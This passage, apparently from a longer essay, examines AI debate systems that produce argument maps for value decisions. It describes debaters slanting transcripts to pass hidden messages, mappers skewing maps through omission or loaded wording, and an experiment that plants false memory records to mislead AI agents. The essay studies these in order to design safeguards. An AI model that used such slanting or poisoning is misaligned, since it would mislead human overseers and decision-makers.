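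As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average of the last several reports, which exposes a small error that always points the same way. An average over 100 reports can reveal nudges ten times smaller than a check on one report can. But the judge has to do more work and must be able to find out what the honest reports would have been.

This is a mathematical result about what a transcript can contain. Holland and colleagues did not test whether people pick up such a message or whether trained debaters would learn to send one. But the result undermines the hope that removing the verdict removes the danger, because the hidden aim never depended on the verdict. In their model, the need to win limits how much a debater can slant the transcript, since one who slants it too far gets caught and loses. A developer who drops the verdict therefore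 needs another way to penalise inaccurate claims, such as the mixed reward, or debaters will have more room to slant.

### The mapper as an unacknowledged judge

Once there is no verdict to influence, the most valuable person to influence is the mapper. The mapper decides what to include, what to merge, how to word each node, where to put it and what it supports or attacks. On the hospital map, A is about the years the younger patient would gain, B about how long the older one has already lived, C about equal claims to the bed, and D about the heart disease that undermines A. These changes would each slant it:

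| Slant | Example | What readers might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | D is missing. | The younger patient would gain more years. |
| Splitting | B appears as three separate nodes. | The case for the younger patient rests on many reasons. |
| Loaded wording | C becomes "Patients deserve the same, however little they would benefit." | Equal treatment means ignoring medical benefit. |
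| Ordering | B is on the opening screen, and C appears only after a click. | Equal treatment is a side issue. |
| Filing under the wrong side | D supports "no" instead of attacking A. | Heart disease is a reason to prefer the older patient. |

Omitting D does the most damage for the least effort. Without D, nothing attacks A, so every consistent reader who accepts what they can defend has to accept A. Filing D under "no" has the same effect on A and also adds a false reason to the "no" side. Splitting one reason into two matters most if the map has scores, since it raised the score for "yes" from 50% to 67% under Betz's measure. It also makes an unscored map look lopsided.

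A judge makes one visible decision, while the mapper of a long debate makes hundreds, most of which look like tidying up. These decisions can slant the map without anyone intending it. A mapper who finds B convincing may see more distinct points in it, and a mapper who reads a padded transcript may be as easy to influence as the readers of the detective debates. If debaters earn a reward for each node, they also have an incentive to manipulate the mapper, as they would a judge who gave a verdict.

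A map is still an improvement on a verdict in one respect, because a reader who distrusts the map can examine a particular node instead of having to accept or reject the whole. Whether slanted maps get corrected depends on whether anyone examines them and what they have to compare them with.

### Safeguards for a map

Linking each node to the debaters' words is the safeguard that takes the least work. The links let a reader check how the mapper worded, merged and filed the points. They don't reveal omissions, because a missing node has no link. The mapper can fix this by linking in both directions, so that every passage of the transcript leads to either a node or a short reason for leaving it out. A reader would then notice if the passage about heart disease had neither. But a reader who follows the links also sees the rhetoric that the mapper removed.

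Sign-off by both debaters catches a slant that hurts one of them, such as omitting D, but not one that hurts neither, such as omitting a lottery. Copies of one model may also overlook the same things. If developers train the mapper to get its maps approved, the surviving errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about human review of safety research done by AI systems.

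A second mapper, given the same transcript but not the first map, could find both kinds of omission if the debaters mentioned the point at all. The second map adds less if both mappers make the same errors, and the errors of AI systems are often strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation among several copies of one model judging the same answers. It was at least 0.94 for one family of models and about 0.7 for another. Errors were still correlated when the judges came from different families.

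*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken a panel. If K judges have equal error rates and an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is proportional to (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K. The panel is therefore equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. Five judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at a correlation of 0.7. In the study, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

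These judges marked answers as good or bad, which is simpler than drawing a map, so the numbers may not apply to maps. They are still a reason to use a person, or at least a very different system with different instructions, for the second map. Comparing two maps from one model will show where its choices vary at random, but won't reveal a bias that appears in both.

Readers could also challenge individual nodes, and somebody would rule on each challenge. The detective experiment suggests that readers would miss many real faults and report many imaginary ones, since almost half of its participants saw bias in debates that nobody had manipulated. Requiring each challenge to name a specific fault, such as a passage that the node misrepresents, would help.

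The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues offer some guidance on who should rule on challenges about facts. Groups of human judges did best when each person voted separately and confident votes counted for more. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussion after the debate added nothing. Among copies of one AI model, discussion could lower accuracy, because judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and assigned different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Voting is less suitable for deciding how to word a contested value, because the majority could end up writing the minority's case.

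Slant from the order of the nodes is the easiest kind to remove, because software can shuffle the nodes on each level so that different readers see different ones first. AI readers need this as well as human ones. Even the more accurate AI judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* changed their choice in 12–15% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two answers.

There is much less evidence from actual maps than from debates and juries. Bąba and Chudziak tested whether a model could review maps, but the faults they planted were mostly errors of form rather than slants. Pirozelli and colleagues found that a second run of the same system could produce a considerably different map, which supports making more than one but doesn't show that comparing them exposes a slant. Bhatia and colleagues have designed links back to the original posts but haven't yet evaluated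 them, and Hahn and colleagues only propose review by both sides. A useful test would be to plant the five slants in a sound map and count how many each safeguard finds and how many false alarms it raises.

### Allowing for errors that nobody has found

Every safeguard so far depends on someone spotting the fault. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute suggested how a debate could tolerate undetected human errors. They assume that people answer most questions correctly but are systematically wrong about a small share, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever answers within that limit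 were wrong.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life, but skilled debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Hilton and Irving leave this problem open. A commenter also asked how anyone could check the value of ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was that a larger team with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly, though the respondent conceded that this isn't a great option, since it sets the level of protection by convenience rather than safety.

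A mapper could apply the idea on a small scale by checking which conclusions would still hold if one arrow were wrong. On the hospital map, D stays accepted whichever arrow is wrong, because nothing attacks it. But the rejection of A depends entirely on the arrow from D, so it would not hold if that arrow were wrong. If the debaters had found a separate, unanswered objection to A, such as unreliable survival estimates, A would stay rejected even if one of the two arrows were wrong. The map could mark conclusions that depend on a single arrow so that people could check those arrows first.

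A reviewer could use a version of the remedy from Holland and colleagues here too. Suppose the reviewer lists 40 close decisions about merging, wording and filing, and notes which side each one helped. Perhaps no single decision is worth disputing. But if 30 or more helped the younger patient's case, the count would be surprising, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give 30 or more heads only about once in 900 tries. A lopsided count would be a reason to recheck the decisions, but not proof of bias, since one side's points may have needed more trimming.

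Both checks concern mistakes that someone could in principle correct, such as a missing objection or an arrow pointing the wrong way. A reader who ranks a fair share of life above equal treatment hasn't made that kind of mistake. Bob should be able to overrule a judgement about what the heart disease implies for life expectancy, but if he could also overrule a reader's ranking of values, he would be choosing the answer for the reader.

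## Do people decide better with both sides laid out than with a recommendation?

A map that leaves readers to rank the values themselves is only useful if they can use it to decide sensibly. Nobody appears to have tested this with maps of value questions. Researchers have compared giving people a recommendation with giving them the evidence on each side, but mostly on questions with right answers, and their results conflict.

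### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most AI decision-support tools work like Bluster.

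Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. The tool may narrow the options, but it then presents evidence for and against each one and leaves the choice to the user. This is meant to reduce both over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. Miller thinks both often happen because people fixate on one possibility. He recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A hospital committee writing a rule faces that kind of decision.

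A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, because people who like the idea of Prudence may not want to do the extra work. Miller describes experiments in which people had to think before they could rely on an AI, for instance by giving their own answer first. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

### Two experiments that disagree

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw an AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

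| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. People who saw the evidence for every price scored significantly better on it than both other groups, and took no longer. They followed far fewer of the AI's mistakes, but also rejected slightly more of its correct predictions. Bad evidence could still mislead people. On one house the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and everyone in a follow-up study who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that one.

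How much people gain from not seeing a prediction depends on how often the AI is wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Compared with showing the prediction, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6. If those figures stayed the same with a better AI, and everyone who rejected a wrong price picked the right one, the two displays would produce equally many correct answers when the AI was right about 76% of the time. Above that level, showing the prediction would do better. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some people who reject a wrong price pick another wrong one.

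Kornowicz (2024, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*) found no significant benefit from laying out both sides. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and smoking. He drew these cases from a pool of 20 individuals, and the AI was right about 15 of the 20. Participants earned more for better estimates.

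| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and visible evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the group with the buttons, which followed Miller's design most closely, did only slightly better on average. The differences between the Brier scores could easily be due to chance. Only 63% of the people with buttons opened both sides of the evidence every time. The groups with AI help also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when they explained their estimates, with 1.6 for people with the buttons compared with about three for people without help. Kornowicz suspects that people with AI help left some of the thinking to the AI.

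The AI's accuracy may explain the conflicting results. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, close to the level at which my calculation predicts no difference between the displays. This is a guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways, and testing it would require varying the AI's accuracy within one experiment. Another possible reason is that Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw the evidence automatically scored better than people who had to click to see it, although not significantly. But they did no better than people who saw only a recommendation, which automatic display can't explain.

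*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar trade-off with written arguments. It compared people who read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false with people who read its case for each answer. Reading both cases helped when the single explanation was wrong and hurt when it was right. Reading both was not significantly better than reading the passages a search had retrieved about the claim. A test of maps should therefore include a group that reads the debate or its sources directly.

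On a value question, nobody knows how often the AI's recommendation is right, so we can't calculate a break-even point. But these experiments support showing the main objections on a map's opening screen. If readers of the hospital's map had to click a button to see the heart disease, many might never learn that the younger patient would gain no more years than the older one.

### When readers get a recommendation as well

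The case for leaving out the verdict depends on how a verdict affects readers who also have the map of considerations. The closest evidence comes from *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), in which 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some themes were absent, but a few misleading words suggested them. The AI's help was right 70% of the time.

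Benk and Miller separated two things that an accuracy score combines: how well a person can tell real themes from impostors, and how much evidence they require before saying yes. Suppose one person accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of impostors, while another accepts 50% and 2%. By the standard formulas, they are about equally good at telling the two apart, but the second requires much more evidence.

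Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation required less evidence than people without AI help, even if they knew more about the task. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people without help.

Another group received a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations. Their threshold fell by 0.21 on Benk and Miller's scale, compared with 0.19 for people who received only the recommendation, so the tools did not undo the recommendation's effect. The threshold of people who explored without a recommendation fell by 0.09, which could be chance.

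This gives limited support to publishing a map without a verdict, because Benk and Miller do not report a direct comparison between the two groups that could explore, and word puzzles are very different from medical decisions. A lower threshold also isn't always worse, since the people without help were cautious and missed real themes. People who explored without a recommendation also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

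A compromise would be to show readers the verdict after they have recorded their own view. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) studied a Norwegian hospital's test of an AI for predicting cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians saw the AI's prediction only after they had decided on treatment. They became willing to trust the AI once they could examine its prediction and compare it with their own assessment. The test involved three clinicians and nine infants, and it did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

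### Reading a diagram

Both sides can be laid out in a diagram or in prose that contains the same reasons. Wang and colleagues compared the two formats in a study of 204 people, who each answered 15 questions. Participants gave an answer, read an AI's reasoning as either a diagram or organised text with the same information, and could then change their answer. In five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

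Some participants worked on verbal problems, such as finding the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The diagram made them 14 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong AI answer, and 20 points less likely on the harder questions, but it made no reliable difference on the easy ones. Other participants worked on visual problems, completing a pattern of shapes. The diagram made them 19 percentage points more likely to reject a correct AI answer, and they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

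Participants preferred the format that made their decisions worse. On verbal problems, they found the diagram less satisfying, harder to use and more demanding than the text. On visual problems, they found it more satisfying and engaging. A hospital that chose a format based on what its staff liked might therefore choose the wrong one.

Debates about values are verbal, so the verbal result is encouraging for maps. However, the benefit was concentrated among people who say they enjoy effortful thinking, so it may not extend to a tired committee member. Each diagram also explained a single AI answer, including some objections, rather than setting out two opposing cases. The experiment therefore tests the format but doesn't show that people benefit from seeing both sides.

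Teachers have used argument maps for much longer, and some report large benefits. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. On the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test, 105 seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average, compared with about half a question for a comparison group of 56 students. The difference between the groups' gains was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a one-semester course. Seminar students also wrote better essays, by 0.87 standard deviations, although only 15 of their essays were included.

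The students were not assigned to the seminar at random, and they received weekly feedback from instructors. Cullen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the maps. They also note that other studies have found gains on the law school test only a third as large as those on a common critical thinking test, and they question the quality of the critical thinking test. Martin Davies and colleagues are more optimistic. Their article, according to the Reboot Foundation's *Can Software Help People Build Better Arguments?*, cites studies in which mapping had two or three times the effect of an ordinary critical thinking course.

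These results are about learning to draw maps. The Princeton students spent five and a half hours a week on exercises in which they had to find unstated premises and decide what supported what. Someone who receives a finished map skips that work. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a textbook chapter, gives two reasons why maps help: people process words and diagrams together better than words alone, and a diagram saves them from holding the whole argument in memory. Both reasons could also apply to readers. But the chapter recommends a dedicated instructor and a lot of practice, which readers of a hospital's map won't have. They might get some of the benefit by drawing a few arrows before they see the mapper's version.

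### When balance misleads

Giving both sides the same space can make a question look evenly balanced when it isn't. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested this with real surveys of economists. In one, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. In another, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

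About 400 participants each saw the exact percentages for economists' answers to one question. Some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, with labels explaining how each had been chosen. On questions where the economists were nearly unanimous, the comments made people think there was much less agreement and made them less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. On divided questions, the comments made little difference.

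Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews, and it was larger when participants had to rate each comment before judging the critics' overall opinion. This could be a problem for maps, which are supposed to make readers attend to every consideration. Readers may think a fringe objection has more support the more closely they examine it.

Labels that state where most experts stand seem to help, but they don't fully solve the problem. Koehler's participants had the most precise label possible, and the comments still affected them. He also describes research on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, which found that the numbers worked better with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which a statement about the consensus on climate change reduced the weight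 people gave to those who deny it.

On the hospital's map, such labels belong on the factual claims. If nine out of ten cardiologists agreed that the younger patient's heart disease would shorten her life to the same extent, the map should give that figure beside the claim. A label saying that 70% of people favour equal treatment is different, because many readers would take it as a vote on the question. Public opinion may still matter, for instance because patients might stop trusting a hospital whose rule they reject, and the mapper can add that as a separate consideration.

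Koehler suggests testing whether it helps to show comments in proportion to how many experts hold each view. A map can't easily show those proportions, because the mapper merges repeated points, but it can show when every reason on one side has failed.

Voters in some American states already receive official pamphlets with arguments for and against ballot measures, usually written by the campaigns. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review adds an independent check. A small panel of voters, selected to resemble the electorate, spends several days questioning both campaigns and outside experts, then writes a short statement for the state's pamphlet with its main findings and the strongest reasons on each side. A hospital could ask a similar panel of patients to review its map. Oregon's review would also be a good place to test the effect of a verdict, by printing the panel's vote in only some copies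 of the statement.

### The risk of hiding the losing claim

Leaving out the minority view would avoid false balance but do harm whenever the majority view was wrong. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with AI agents in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*. Three agents answered questions from a shared memory of past conversations, debating for two rounds before a judge gave the final answer. The researchers planted false records that contradicted true ones and gave them later dates, so a system that trusted the newest record would choose the false one.

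One version of the memory showed the agents only the highest-ranked record. The other showed all the conflicting records it found, with their sources and ranking. On 122 questions with a planted contradiction, showing all the conflicting records raised the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7. Both versions processed about the same amount of text.

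The gain of 0.340 came after the researchers let the memory search through more records. Under the limit they had set in advance, most of the contradictions never reached the agents, and the gain was only 0.084. This is another reason to care about a map's coverage.

The readers in this experiment were machines answering factual questions, so it provides little evidence about how a committee would handle a conflict between equal treatment and a fair share of life. The experiment shows the harm of hiding lower-ranked records, but because the agents could always see which record ranked highest, it doesn't test the effect of withholding that information. An AI judge that chose between two factual claims and deleted the other would take the same risk as the first version of the memory.

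### Judging a decision without an answer key

To find out whether maps improve decisions about values, experimenters need a measure other than accuracy. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, since Wang and colleagues found that people preferred the format that served them worse. Agreement is no better, because committee members who all follow the same recommendation will agree perfectly whether or not any of them has thought about the question.

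Experimenters can measure how well readers understand the view they reject. The Princeton seminar's readings included a famous philosophical defence of abortion, and a teacher can tell whether a student has understood that argument without deciding whether it is right. A grader who did not know who had taken the seminar scored seminar students' essays 0.97 standard deviations higher for understanding. In the hospital case, experimenters could ask readers who favour equal treatment to write the argument for a fair share of life. People who hold the fair-share view could then say whether the text represents them. Readers could simply copy the map, so it would be better to ask about a new case, such as patients aged 30 and 34.

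A second measure is whether a view lasts when someone challenges it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gave older adults two well-known dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. After reading an AI's argument against their own judgement, 32% reversed it in one dilemma and 37% in the other. The study did not test arguments from people for comparison, so the AI may not have been the cause. Someone who reverses may have good reason to, but many reversals suggest that people had not considered the argument before. Fewer people should reverse if a map containing the argument has already informed their judgement.

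Measuring stability alone would also reward stubbornness, since a reader who ignores the whole map will have a very stable view. Experimenters therefore need a third measure: whether readers can say what would change their minds, and whether it does. A committee member might say, "I'd give the bed to the younger patient if she stood to gain at least twenty more years." A week later, the experimenter could present several cases, including one in which she would gain thirty and another that differs from the original only in irrelevant details or the order of the arguments.

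Benk and Miller's measure of how well people tell real themes from impostors could combine these results. Suppose 60% of readers change their answer when they meet the condition they named, and 10% change it when only the wording is different. Their score would be about 1.5. If 30% changed their answer in both cases, the score would be zero, because wording would influence them as much as their own reasons. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, and readers with opposite values can score equally well.

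Readers should also be free to stay undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models choose between two patients who need a kidney. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models usually picked a patient. The study treats indecision as a meaningful outcome. A hospital still needs a rule for such cases, so experimenters could ask undecided readers whether they would accept a lottery.

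Experimenters could test this directly by taking one debate about the hospital bed, giving different readers a map, the same map with a verdict, a verdict with its reasons, or both cases in ordinary prose, and comparing the readers on these measures. If readers of the map with a verdict did as well on every measure as readers of the map alone, there would be little reason to withhold the verdict for the readers' sake.
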